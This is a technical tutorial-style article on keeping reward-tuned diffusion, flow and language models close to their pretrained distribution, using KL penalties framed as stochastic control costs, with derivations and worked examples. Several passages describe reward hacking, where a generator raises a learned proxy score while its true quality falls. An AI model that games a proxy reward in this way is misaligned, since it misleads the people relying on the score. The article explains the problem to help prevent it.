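# Keeping a reward-guided generative model close to its pretrained distribution: KL penalties as a control cost

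## What does it mean to steer a pretrained generator with a reward, and why keep it close?

A pretrained generator is a neural network that produces new images, sentences or protein sequences resembling those in a large collection of examples. Users often want more than resemblance. An illustrator wants pictures that people find attractive, a biologist wants proteins that bind to a chosen target, and a company wants answers that customers rate as helpful. Engineers express such a goal as a reward r(x), a function that assigns a number to each finished output x, and then steer the generator towards outputs with high rewards.

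A well-known hazard of steering with a reward is that a generator that moves far enough from what it learned in pretraining can earn higher and higher rewards while its outputs get worse. The standard precaution is to penalize that distance. The base model (or reference model) is the pretrained generator before any reward is applied, and p_base(x) is the probability that it produces x, or the probability density if outputs are continuous, as images are. If the generator takes a prompt, all the distributions below are conditional on that prompt.

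### Three ways to produce a sample

There is no single best picture of a dog, but some pictures are more plausible than others. *An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (Holderrieth and Erives, 2026) therefore treats generation as drawing a sample from a probability distribution. Diffusion models, flow models and language models draw samples in different ways.

A diffusion model starts from pure noise and turns it into an image gradually. Its training begins at the other end: as Tang (2024), in *Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control*, sets out, a forward process adds noise to real examples until only noise remains, and the network learns what it needs to run that process backwards. To sample, one draws an array X_0 of Gaussian random numbers, as large as the image, and divides the time from 0 to 1 into n steps of length h = 1/n. Each step applies the update

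X_{t+h} = X_t + h · b(X_t, t) + σ_t · √h · ε

Here b(X_t, t) is the network's output, which gives the direction to shift every pixel. The noise ε is freshly drawn from a Gaussian, and σ_t sets how much of it is added. After n steps, X_1 is the finished image. As the steps shrink toward zero, the update becomes a stochastic differential equation with drift term b.

A flow model uses the same update with σ_t = 0, which leaves a deterministic ordinary differential equation, dX_t/dt = b(X_t, t). The starting noise is the only source of randomness, so the same noise always produces the same image.

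Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt and the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The sampler draws one, appends it, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and anyone with access to the model can compute it by adding up logarithms. For a diffusion model, the probability p_base(x) of an image x is harder to compute, because it is an integral over the infinitely many noisy paths that lead to x. Much of the theory of reward-guided diffusion therefore works with paths instead of final outputs.

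### Why a learned reward fails away from its data

Some rewards are exact, such as a program that checks the answer to a sum, but many are learned, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual recipe for chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides this recipe into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them, and then tune the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert calls the reward model's score "at best a proxy objective". The optimiser raises this score, the proxy reward, as a stand-in for the quality we want, the true objective.

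Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control*, explain where a proxy reward can differ from the true objective. Suppose that raters have scored n examples and someone fits the proxy reward to their scores by least squares. Statistical theory then bounds the average squared gap between the proxy reward and the true objective, and the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. But the average is over the distribution that supplied the examples, so the bound implies nothing about outputs outside that distribution's support, the set of outputs to which it gives any probability. It also implies little about rare outputs inside the support, because a kind of picture that turns up once in a hundred draws contributes only a hundredth of its squared error to the average. An optimiser looks for outputs with unusually high proxy rewards,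 including those that the proxy overrates.

Reward hacking, or over-optimisation, occurs when the proxy reward rises while the true objective falls. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* when they trained the image generator Janus-Pro on HPS, a learned score that predicts which pictures people prefer. HPS and a separate aesthetic score both rose, but the pictures matched their prompts less well and became over-saturated and unrealistic, with defects such as duplicated limbs. To see why the reward had not discouraged the defects, Hong and colleagues assembled and scored 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one visibly flawed one. HPS ranked the clean picture higher in 108 pairs, barely better than chance. Across eight existing rewards, accuracy ranged from 39% to 68%, counting a tie as half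 correct.

A better reward would help, and Hong and colleagues built one that reached 80% on the same pairs. But there are reasons to stay near the base model whatever the flaws in the score. The base model's distribution holds a lot of information about what realistic outputs look like, most of which no reward measures. It also holds variety, which is valuable in itself. Uehara and colleagues give the example of a laboratory that wants many different protein candidates to test, not many copies of the top-scoring one. Some failures are also hard to recognise in a single picture. For these, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a check that compares each picture with one that the frozen base model makes from the same prompt.

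### Measuring the distance

To charge for distance one needs a measure of it, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q it is

KL(p ‖ q) = E_p[ log( p(x) / q(x) ) ]

The KL divergence of p from q is the average, over outputs drawn from p, of the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under p and its probability under q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if p and q are the same distribution. At 1 nat, a typical sample from p is about 2.7 times as likely under p as under q.

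The KL divergence depends on the order of its two arguments. The reverse KL, KL(p ‖ p_base), averages over the tuned model's samples. It is large when the tuned model often produces outputs that the base model rarely produces, and infinite when the tuned model gives some probability to outputs that the base model never produces. The forward KL, KL(p_base ‖ p), averages over the base model's samples (or over the training data, which they imitate). It is large when the tuned model has stopped producing outputs that the base model produces. Penalties for departing from the base model normally use the reverse KL, and this choice affects how much variety the tuned model keeps.

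KL depends on probabilities, not on how similar two outputs look. Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, gives an extreme example. If one distribution always returns 0 and another always returns a number very slightly different from 0, the KL divergence between them is infinite in both directions. A reported KL value also limits how much the probability of any event can differ between p and q. By Pinsker's inequality, the difference is at most √(KL/2). At 0.02 nats, this limit is ten percentage points. At 2 nats or more, it is at least 100 points, so the inequality no longer rules anything out.

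### The penalised objective and its optimum

The objective that most of this literature shares is

J(p) = E_p[r(x)] − β KL(p ‖ p_base)

The penalty strength β is a price per nat. At β = 0.5, a change that moves the model one nat further away must raise the average reward by more than 0.5 to be worth making. (Many authors multiply the reward by λ = 1/β instead of multiplying the penalty by β. Lu does this and calls the multiplier β, so his large β is a small β here.)

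The best possible p has a closed form, and finding it takes a few lines. Define the tilted distribution as

p_tilt(x) = p_base(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(r(x)/β) over the base model's samples, the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β log(p_tilt(x)/p_base(x)) + β log Z. Substitute this for the reward in J:

J(p) = β log Z + β E_p[log(p_tilt/p_base)] − β E_p[log(p/p_base)]

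J(p) = β log Z − β KL(p ‖ p_tilt)

The first term does not depend on p. The second is never positive and is zero only at p = p_tilt, so the tilted distribution is the unique optimum. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, stresses that the argument needs no calculus, only the fact that KL is never negative and is zero only for identical distributions. Z must be finite, as Tang's version of the result assumes, and an upper bound on the reward ensures this. Dymetman also traces the formula through several fields that arrived at it separately, including statistical physics, where it is the Boltzmann distribution, and the control theory of Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007). Researchers who tune language models largely rediscovered it.

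The last line of the derivation also shows that any other distribution p falls short of the best value by exactly β KL(p ‖ p_tilt). Maximising reward minus penalty is therefore the same as fitting p to the tilted distribution by minimising reverse KL.

The tilt multiplies the odds of output x over output y by exp((r(x) − r(y))/β). Only differences in reward matter, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Lu points out that conditioning on an observation by Bayes' rule is a special case, in which the base model is the prior, r(x) is the log-likelihood of the observation given x, and β = 1.

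When β is very large and the rewards are bounded, exp(r(x)/β) is close to 1 for every output, so the optimum is close to the base model. As β shrinks towards zero, the probability concentrates on the highest-reward outputs that the base model can produce. Uehara and colleagues show that when β is exactly zero, the penalty disappears and the optimum is the highest reward anywhere, including regions where the proxy reward has no data. With any positive β, an output with zero base probability keeps zero probability, since zero times any finite factor is zero. *DreOPD* (2026), a paper on flow models, states the general result that the tilted distribution and the base model have the same support when rewards are bounded.

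This protection is weaker in practice than it sounds. A language model typically gives every token some positive probability, and a diffusion model whose last step adds Gaussian noise gives positive density to every possible array of pixels. The tilt's exponential factor can then make a tiny probability large. The restriction also applies to good outputs. The tilt cannot create what the base model never produces, and it raises the probability of a rare output only as far as its reward allows. *GARDO* (2025), which presents a method for tuning image generators, argues that a conventional KL penalty restrains reward hacking but often slows learning and limits exploration of new kinds of high-reward image.

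### A worked example

Suppose a prompt is for a photograph of a tennis player and the base model can produce only three pictures. The proxy reward is accurate for two of them and badly wrong for the third.

| Picture | Base probability | Proxy reward | True quality | Tilted probability, β = 1 | Tilted probability, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain photo | 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Well-composed photo | 0.29 | 2 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
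| Garish picture with a third arm | 0.01 | 4 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.59 |

For β = 1, the three unnormalised weights are 0.70 × e¹ = 1.90, 0.29 × e² = 2.14 and 0.01 × e⁴ = 0.55. They sum to Z = 4.59, and dividing each by Z gives the fifth column. For β = 0.5, the exponents double, the weights become 5.17, 15.83 and 29.81, and the garish picture accounts for more than half of the total.

At β = 1 the penalty is strong enough to keep true quality from falling. The average proxy reward rises from 1.32 under the base model to 1.82, and the average true quality rises slightly, from 1.28 to 1.35. At β = 0.5 the average proxy reward rises to 3.07, but the average true quality falls to 0.72. This is reward hacking, and it happens at the exact optimum of a penalised objective. The value of J would not reveal it, because J also rises, from 1.32 for the base model to 3.07 − 0.5 × 2.21 = 1.96, where 2.21 nats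 is the reverse KL.

The cause is the averaging described earlier. The proxy reward looks accurate on the base model's samples because it is wrong on only 1% of them. Its error there is 4 points, or 16 when squared, so the mean squared error is 0.16. On samples from the tilted distribution at β = 0.5, the same reward function has a mean squared error of 9.4, because far more of those samples are pictures it scores wrongly.

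This example also shows that KL is asymmetric. At β = 0.5, the reverse KL is 2.21 nats and comes almost entirely from the garish picture, which is 59 times as common as before. The forward KL is 1.29 nats and comes from the plain photo, which is now one seventh as common. A fourth picture with a base probability of zero and a proxy reward of 100 would stay at probability zero for every positive β, but would have probability one at β = 0.

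### Changing the weights or changing the sampling

The tilted distribution specifies how often each output should appear, but not how to generate it. Fine-tuning changes the generator's weights, either by reinforcement learning on sampled outputs or by passing the gradient of the reward back through the sampling steps. The extra computation happens during training, and the new model then needs about as much computation per sample as the old one. Steering leaves the weights unchanged and intervenes each time the generator runs. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, a tutorial by Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), presents nearly all steering methods for diffusion models as approximations to the same tilted distribution that penalised fine-tuning is meant to produce.

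The simplest kind of steering is best-of-N, which draws N outputs from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. A larger N steers more strongly toward high reward. When the reward has a known maximum r_max, the rejection method that Tang describes samples exactly from the tilted distribution. It draws an output from the base model, accepts it with probability exp((r(x) − r_max)/β), and otherwise draws again. In the tennis example, this takes an average of 12 draws per accepted picture at β = 1 and 59 at β = 0.5. Lu discusses another method, which draws a fixed batch, weights each output by exp(r(x)/β), and resamples from the batch using those weights. This is exact only for an infinite batch. With 50 draws, the picture that should get 59% of the weight at β = 0.5 is missing from the batch three times in five.

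More efficient methods intervene before the output is complete. Guidance adds a gradient to the drift term at every step. Sequential Monte Carlo runs many unfinished samples in parallel, duplicating the promising ones and dropping the rest. Both methods act on noisy, unfinished samples, but the reward applies to finished outputs. Uehara and colleagues warned in their 2024 paper that adding the gradient of r at each step is therefore not valid, because the sampler needs a prediction of the reward each sample will receive once it is finished. The 2025 tutorial lists ease of use as an advantage of steering. Many steering methods need no training, and several work with rewards that have no gradient, such as the physics simulations common in molecular design. However, every output takes more computation. Steering can also be applied after fine-tuning to push outputs further toward high reward.

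Reward hacking can occur even when the model's weights are frozen. *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports an experiment that optimised only the starting noise to raise an aesthetic score. Without regularisation of the noise, the aesthetic score rose while two other quality scores, not used in the optimisation, steadily fell. Steering a frozen model therefore needs a penalty for departing from the pretrained distribution as much as fine-tuning does. For diffusion models, the same form of penalty can serve both, because fine-tuning and guidance both add a term u, the control input, to the base model's sampling dynamics, and one can penalise the size of u.

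## Why does a cost on the control input measure distance from the base model?

Adding a control input u to the base model's sampling dynamics gives the equation

dX_t = [ b(X_t, t) + σ_t u(X_t, t) ] dt + σ_t dB_t

Here b is the base model's drift term and dB_t is Brownian noise, the continuous-time counterpart of the Gaussian noise the sampler adds at each step. When u = 0, the equation describes the base model. The control u can depend on the current noisy sample and the time, so in practice a neural network usually computes it.

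Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2025), in *Adjoint Matching*, treat fine-tuning as a problem in stochastic optimal control, the mathematics of steering a noisy system at the lowest cost. With a penalty strength β, the task is to choose u to maximise

J(u) = E[ r(X_1) − β ∫₀¹ ½‖u(X_t, t)‖² dt ]

The reward depends only on the finished sample, while the running cost accumulates along the whole path. Engineers often penalize squared control effort, which might represent fuel use. Here, the squared penalty is justified because its expected total equals a KL divergence from the base model, in nats. The factor of one half and the σ in front of u make the equality exact.

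### From one step to a whole path

Suppose the sampler is at x and takes a step of length h. Under the base model the next state is Gaussian, with mean x + hb and variance hσ² in every coordinate. The control moves the mean by hσu and leaves the variance alone. For two Gaussians with the same variance s² and means a distance m apart, the KL divergence is m²/(2s²). With m = hσ‖u‖ and s² = hσ², this becomes

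KL of one step = (hσ‖u‖)² / (2hσ²) = ½‖u‖² h

The controlled sampler's next state is its mean plus σ√h ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. The log-ratio of that state's probability with control to its probability without is ½‖ε + √h u‖² − ½‖ε‖², which equals √h u·ε + ½h‖u‖². The first term averages to zero because ε has mean zero, and the second is the KL divergence. *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) states the same result for control problems in general. *Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (Han, Razaviyayn and Xu, 2024) proves it for DDPM, a standard noisy sampler for diffusion models.

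The steps then add up. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the log-ratio for the path is the sum of the log-ratios for the steps. Averaging over the controlled model's paths gives

KL(controlled paths ‖ base paths) = E[ Σ ½‖u(X_t, t)‖² h ]

This is a reverse KL. As h shrinks, the sum becomes the integral in J. The continuous result is a consequence of Girsanov's theorem, which gives the probability ratio between two diffusions that differ only in their drift terms. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues write it as

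KL( p_u(X | X_0) ‖ p_base(X | X_0) ) = E[ ∫₀¹ ½‖u(X_t, t)‖² dt ]

Both processes must start from the same state X_0, which is why X_0 appears behind the bar. If a method also changes the distribution of the starting noise, the KL between the two starting distributions comes on top. (Even when the starting distribution is unchanged, its randomness can pull the optimum away from the tilted distribution, a problem for the next section.)

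The two processes must also have the same noise level. Raising σ by 1% adds about 0.0001 nats of KL divergence per coordinate at each step, however short the step is. For an array of 16,000 numbers, the total is about 80 nats over 50 steps and 1,600 nats over 1,000 steps, and it grows without limit as the steps get shorter. The control can therefore change the drift but not the noise level. The noise must also be greater than zero, so the identity does not cover a flow model's deterministic sampler.

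### A worked example

A simple example is the base model dX = dB, which starts at 0 and runs for one unit of time. Its outputs follow N(0, 1), the Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. With the reward r(x) = ax, the tilted distribution has density proportional to exp(−x²/2 + ax/β), so it is N(a/β, 1). A constant control u = a/β produces this distribution because it shifts the endpoint of every path by a/β. Its running cost is ½(a/β)², which equals the KL divergence between N(a/β, 1) and N(0, 1).

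With a = 2, the numbers are:

| β | Optimal control | Output distribution | Average reward | Running cost = KL (nats) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | N(2, 1) | 4 | 2 | 4 − 1 × 2 = 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | N(4, 1) | 8 | 8 | 8 − 0.5 × 8 = 4 |

Halving β doubles the shift and quadruples the divergence. At β = 0.5, half of the outputs exceed 4, a value that the base model exceeds about three times in 100,000. Each sampling step still makes only a small change. If the sampler takes 50 steps at β = 1, each one moves the mean by 0.04, adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.14, and adds 0.04 nats to the divergence, for a total of 2 nats.

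The running cost measures the path KL, which equals the output KL here only because the control is optimal. A control that is zero for the first half of the time and twice as strong as the optimal control for the second half produces the same outputs but has twice the running cost.

### The value function and the optimal control

For most rewards the right control is less obvious. A sampler builds its path one step at a time, so the right control at each intermediate state depends on what can still be achieved from there. The value function V(x, t) measures this. It is the maximum, over all controls, of the expected reward minus β times the remaining running cost, starting from state x at time t. No running cost remains at the end, so V(x, 1) = r(x).

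One step before the end, the controller chooses a distribution p for the next state x′ to maximise E_p[V(x′, 1)] − β KL(p ‖ p_base), where p_base now stands for the base model's distribution over next states. This is the penalised objective of the previous section with V in place of r. Its best value is therefore β log E_base[exp(V(x′, 1)/β)]. Repeating the argument backwards, the logarithm from each step cancels the exponential in the step before it, which leaves

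V(x, t) = β log E_base[ exp(r(X_1)/β) | X_t = x ]

The right-hand side contains no control, so one can estimate it by running the base model from x many times, scoring the finished samples, and averaging the exponentiated scores. As Uehara and colleagues (2024) explain, the value is high at points from which the base model can reach high rewards without control.

The exponential weights high-reward runs heavily. Suppose one run in a hundred from x ends with a reward of 4 and the others end with 0. The plain average is 0.04, but at β = 0.5 the value is 1.71, because the penalty on steering is small enough for a controller to make the high-reward outcome much more common. When β is very large, the penalty leaves little room for steering, and the value approaches 0.04.

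The optimal control follows from the same step. The best distribution for the next state is the base model's Gaussian multiplied by exp(V(x′, t+h)/β) and rescaled. Over a short step V is nearly a straight line in x′, and multiplying a Gaussian of variance s² by exp(g·x′) moves its mean by s²g without changing its shape. Here g = ∇V/β and s² = hσ², so the mean moves by hσ²∇V/β. The control moves it by hσu. Equating the two gives

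u*(x, t) = σ_t ∇V(x, t) / β

Todorov points out that a controller of this kind can shift the base model's Gaussian but cannot reshape it. In the limit of short steps, this restriction doesn't matter because the optimal controller only shifts the Gaussian. In the worked example, V(x, t) = ax + a²(1 − t)/(2β) has slope a in x everywhere, so the formula gives the constant control a/β.

### Why the reward's own gradient is the wrong push

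Written out in full, the term to add to the drift is

σ_t u* = σ_t² ∇ log E_base[ exp(r(X_1)/β) | X_t = x ]

At t = 1, no noise remains to average over, so this reduces to σ²∇r(x)/β. At earlier times the two generally differ. The difference doesn't appear in the worked example because a linear reward has the same slope everywhere, so the remaining noise cannot change it.

When the reward is curved, steering by its gradient differs from the optimal control. With the same base model, β = 1 and a reward of −5(x − 2)², the best output is 2 and the tilted distribution is N(1.82, 0.09). The optimal control at x is 10(2 − x) / (1 + 10(1 − t)), while the reward's gradient is 10(2 − x) at all times. At the start, the optimal control is 1.8 and the gradient is 20. Steering by the gradient produces N(2.00, 0.05), which is too narrow and too close to the target. It raises the average reward from −0.62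 to −0.25, but its running cost is 12.4 nats, compared with 2.4 for the optimal control. The optimal control is weaker at first because early corrections are mostly wasted, since later noise will disturb whatever they achieve.

The optimal control can even point away from the nearest high-reward point. *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* (Kappen, 2005) analyses a particle that drifts randomly towards a wall with two narrow openings, at x = 1 and x = −1. The optimal control with time T to go, in units where the noise variance is 1, is (tanh(x/T) − x)/T. For a particle at x = 0.5 with two units of time left, this is −0.13, a push towards the solid wall between the openings. With half a unit left it is +0.52, towards the nearer opening. Early on, the noise is likely to carry the particle to one opening or the other, so the optimal policy is to stay near the centre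 and delay the choice. The reward's gradient doesn't indicate which way to push, because every point of the solid wall is equally bad.

Guidance methods approximate the optimal control. Classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol introduced in 2021, uses a classifier trained on noisy images and adds the gradient of log p(y | X_t), where y is the desired label. Suppose the reward is log p(y | X_1), the log-probability that the finished image has the label, and β = 1. Then exp(r) is p(y | X_1), its average over the base model's ways of finishing the image is p(y | X_t), and the value function is log p(y | X_t). A perfect noisy-image classifier would therefore give the optimal control. Users often multiply the gradient by a factor w above 1 to strengthen the effect, but the result is not the optimal control for a reward w times as large. That control requires the average of p(y | X_1)^w,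 which is not the same as p(y | X_t)^w.

Other rewards do not come with such a classifier. Uehara and colleagues link guidance to the optimal control by approximating the logarithm of the average exponential with the plain average, which makes the push σ²∇E_base[r(X_1) | X_t = x]/β. This corrects the error of scoring an unfinished sample as if it were finished, but it ignores how widely the final rewards are spread. In the curved example it corrects nothing, because the current position is already the best forecast of the final one. The push at the start is still 11 times too strong at β = 1, though only 1.1 times too strong at β = 100. The approximation is therefore good when the penalty is strong compared with the spread of rewards, but poor for strong steering. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call guidance terms a heuristic and say it is not well understood which distribution they produce.

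### Two ways of writing the control

Papers differ in whether they put σ in the dynamics or in the cost. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues add σu to the drift and penalize ½‖u‖². Uehara and colleagues add u to the drift and penalize ‖u‖²/(2σ²), as Todorov does. If v is the control in the second version, then v = σu and ‖v‖²/(2σ²) = ½‖u‖², so both versions describe the same paths with the same cost. The optimal control is σ∇V/β in the first version and σ²∇V/β in the second, which is why published formulas for it can differ by a factor of σ. Han and colleagues use a third version, in which the control is the fine-tuned model's entire score (the network output that directs the denoising) and the penalty is on its squared difference from the pretrained score.

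In the second version, adding 1 to the drift for a tenth of a unit of time adds 0.05 nats to the KL divergence when σ = 1 and 5 nats when σ = 0.1. The same push adds more when σ is small because noise is less likely to have produced it by chance. A penalty of ½‖v‖² regardless of the noise level would still discourage large changes, but the total would not be a KL divergence unless σ were 1.

Kappen had already built this restriction into his control problems. He allowed a general quadratic cost ½uᵀRu, where R is a matrix, but his method requires R to be proportional to the inverse of the noise covariance. The constant of proportionality, which he called λ, plays the role of β here. (It is not the λ of the fine-tuning papers that multiply the reward.)

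### Where the idea came from

Control theorists adopted this cost because it made hard problems solvable. The value function of a noisy control problem normally satisfies a nonlinear partial differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, which is impractical to solve on a grid beyond a few dimensions. Kappen replaced the value function with its exponential, a substitution he traces to Schrödinger and, in control theory, to Fleming in 1978. When noise and control cost are inversely related, the nonlinear terms cancel and the equation becomes linear. Its solution is an average over uncontrolled paths, so one can simulate forwards instead of computing backwards from the end, as Kappen explains in *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*.

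Kappen's method computes the control without a gradient. It runs the uncontrolled process many times from the current state, weights each run by its exponentiated success, and uses those weights to average the noise from the start of each run. This works poorly when successful runs are rare. In a second two-opening problem, with openings several standard deviations from most starting points, 100,000 plain runs gave errors of up to about 6 in the optimal cost. Sampling around good trajectories instead cut the largest error to about 0.1 with 100 runs per starting point. Estimating a generator's value function by sampling its base model has the same problem when high rewards are rare.

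Todorov's 2006 paper *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* also derives a linear equation, but for discrete states and without Gaussian noise. The controller can rescale the transition probabilities of an uncontrolled Markov chain freely, but it cannot make an impossible transition possible. The control cost is the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the old. In an example from Todorov's 2009 paper, a fair coin incurs a cost of 1 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Making heads impossible would incur a control cost of log 2 = 0.69 nats, and the optimal controller instead lowers the probability of heads to 0.27. The paper's supplement derives the continuous equation from the discrete one as the time step shrinks.

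The name "KL control" comes from *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gomez and Opper, 2009). Todorov had already written the control cost of each step as a KL divergence. The paper writes the control cost of the entire path as one KL divergence and recovers Kappen's quadratic cost by making the steps Gaussian. The optimal path distribution is then the uncontrolled one multiplied by the exponentiated negative cost. This is the same tilted distribution as before, but over paths instead of outputs.

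One of their experiments shows the effect of a high control cost. Eight blocks stand in two equal piles, the uncontrolled dynamics move blocks at random, and the state cost is lowest when all the blocks are in one pile. With a weight of 10 on the state cost, the optimal controller builds a single pile in eight moves. With a weight of 2, which corresponds to a β five times as large, it moves no blocks.

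### Costs based on other divergences

Other divergences can replace KL in the penalty. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) extends the theory to Rényi divergences, which include KL as a special case. *Diffusion Controller* (Yang, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar generalisation for diffusion models by penalising an f-divergence at each denoising step. An f-divergence is the average of f(p/p_base) under the base model, where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Setting f(w) = w log w gives KL.

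Under KL, penalizing each step is equivalent to penalizing the whole path once. Yang and colleagues show that for other f-divergences, the two penalties generally lead to different optimal outputs. The step-by-step derivation above relied on the logarithm turning a product of probabilities into a sum, and other choices of f lack that property.

If the penalty applies to the whole path, the optimum is still the base distribution times a weight that depends on the reward. For KL the weight is exponential. For the family of α-divergences it is a power of the reward, cut off at zero. With α = 2, a form of the chi-squared divergence, the weight is linear in the reward, 1 + (r − c)/τ, where τ is the penalty strength and c makes the probabilities sum to one. In the earlier tennis example, this penalty at τ = 0.5 gives an average proxy reward of 1.87 and a true quality of 1.62, with the garish picture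 at 6%. The KL penalty at β = 1 gave about the same proxy reward, but a true quality of only 1.35 and nearly twice as many garish pictures. A linear weight promotes a rare output with an extreme score less than an exponential weight does, but at τ = 0.01 the garish picture still gets all the probability.

The experiments in *Diffusion Controller* hardly test this possibility. Yang and colleagues set α = 1.0005 in their main reward-weighted runs, which is very close to KL, the limit as α approaches 1. An image that scores 0.001 above the baseline gets a weight of 7.38 under their formula and 7.39 under the exponential formula for KL. Their reinforcement-learning runs used a KL penalty.

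The experiments do test a network design suggested by the form of the optimal control. Since the optimum is the pretrained model plus a correction, Yang and colleagues froze Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open text-to-image model, and trained a side network of 12 million parameters to supply the correction. The side network uses only the frozen model's intermediate predictions, so the method also suits a model whose weights are secret. After reinforcement learning on HPS-v2, a version of the learned preference score discussed earlier, images made with the side network outscored the original model's for 70% of prompts, compared with 52% for a plainer side network. LoRA, a common method that inserts small trainable matrices into the model itself, reached 90%, and combining it with the side network reached about 93%. These percentages are based on the training reward, so they measure how well each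 design raises the proxy. Human raters who compared the reinforcement-learning models also preferred the new designs to their respective baselines.

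## When does penalising the path give the intended outputs?

The running cost measures the KL divergence between whole sampling paths, but users see only the final outputs. When the penalty applies to outputs alone, the optimum is the tilted distribution. Whether a path penalty leads to the same optimum depends on how much the starting noise influences the final output.

### Path KL and output KL

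The probability of a path is the probability of its final output times the probability of the path given that output. The log-ratio of two path probabilities is therefore a sum of two parts, and averaging over the controlled model's paths gives

KL(p_u(X) ‖ p_base(X)) = KL(p_u(X_1) ‖ p_base(X_1)) + E[ KL( p_u(X | X_1) ‖ p_base(X | X_1) ) ]

Here X is the whole path and X_1 is its final output. The left-hand side is the path KL, and the first term on the right is the output KL. The last term is an average of KL divergences, so it cannot be negative, and the path KL is at least as large as the output KL. The distribution of paths that lead to a given output is called a bridge. The path KL and the output KL are equal exactly when the two models have the same bridge for every output the controlled model produces.

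The late-pushing control from the previous section's example has a running cost of 4 nats at β = 1, but its output KL is only 2 nats. The other 2 nats come from the bridges. Among paths that end at the same place, the late-pushing sampler's midpoint is on average 1 unit lower than the base model's. The base model's midpoint has a standard deviation of 0.5 among these paths, so the shift is two standard deviations and adds 2²/2 = 2 nats.

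The running cost is therefore an upper bound on how far the outputs have moved from the base model's. If it is low, the outputs must be close to the base model's, but it can be high partly because of changes to the path that don't affect the outputs.

### Why the optimal process keeps the base model's bridges

Substituting this sum into the penalised objective gives

J = { E[r(X_1)] − β KL(outputs) } − β E[ KL(bridges) ]

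Suppose first that the optimiser can choose any distribution over paths, including the distribution of the starting noise. It can then choose the distribution of outputs separately from the bridges, which are the distributions of paths leading to each given output. The reward depends only on the final output, so changing the base model's bridges adds to the penalty without increasing the reward. The optimum therefore keeps those bridges and draws the outputs from the tilted distribution. Uehara and colleagues prove this in their 2024 paper and call it bridge preservation.

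The rejection method from the first section has the same property. It runs the base model and accepts or rejects each path based only on its final reward, so accepted paths with the same output have the same distribution as in the base model. The method does change the distribution of the starting noise, because starts that tend to lead to low rewards are accepted less often.

Uehara and colleagues give the general formula. At every time t, the optimal process has the base model's density at x multiplied by exp(V(x, t)/β)/Z, where V is the value function and Z is the same constant at all times. At t = 0 this becomes

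ν*(x) = p_0(x) exp(V(x, 0)/β) / Z

where p_0 is the usual Gaussian distribution of the starting noise and ν* is the optimal one. They differ whenever some starting noises have better prospects than others. Most samplers draw X_0 from the same Gaussian before and after fine-tuning, so they cannot make this change.

### The initial value function bias

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues work out what happens when the starting distribution stays fixed. (They minimise a cost, so their value function has the opposite sign.) The control problem then splits into a separate problem for each starting noise X_0. Each is a penalised objective of the familiar kind, so its solution is a tilt of the base model's paths from that start:

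p*(X | X_0) = p_base(X | X_0) exp(r(X_1)/β) / Z(X_0)

The constant Z(X_0) makes the probabilities of all paths from X_0 sum to one. It is the average of exp(r(X_1)/β) over the base model's paths from X_0, which by the formula in the previous section equals exp(V(X_0, 0)/β). Multiplying by p_0(X_0) and ignoring everything between the two ends of the path gives

p*(X_0, X_1) = p_base(X_0, X_1) exp( (r(X_1) − V(X_0, 0)) / β )

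Summing over the starting noise gives the distribution of outputs:

p*(X_1) = p_base(X_1) exp(r(X_1)/β) · E_base[ exp(−V(X_0, 0)/β) | X_1 ]

Without the last factor, this would be the tilted distribution up to a constant. The factor gives extra weight to outputs from unpromising starts, an effect that Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call the initial value function bias. The bias comes from the wrong mixture of starts, even though the control from each start is optimal.

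Suppose the starting noise determines whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, with equal probability, and later noise determines only the pose. A reward of 1 for dogs and 0 for cats, with β = 0.5, should raise the share of dogs to 88%. The controlled sampler still produces 50% dogs, even with a lower β, because half of its starts lead to cats and no control can change that.

The bias disappears if all paths start from the same point, as in the previous section's worked example. A language model starts from its prompt and has no initial noise, so it has no such bias either.

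### A worked example

Let the starting noise X_0 follow N(0, 1 − s²), and let the base model add Gaussian noise of total variance s² at a constant rate. The outputs then follow N(0, 1) for any s² between 0 and 1. With the reward r(x) = ax, the tilted distribution is N(a/β, 1), as before.

From a start at x_0, the base model's output follows N(x_0, s²). The value function there is ax_0 + a²s²/(2β), so its slope is a. The noise level is σ = s, which makes the optimal control u = sa/β. This control moves every output by σu = as²/β, which is only a fraction s² of the intended shift. The path KL is ½s²(a/β)², and the output KL is ½s⁴(a/β)². For a/β = 2, where the tilted distribution has mean 2 and an output KL of 2 nats, the results are:

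| Variance s² of the added noise | Mean output | Output KL (nats) | Path KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
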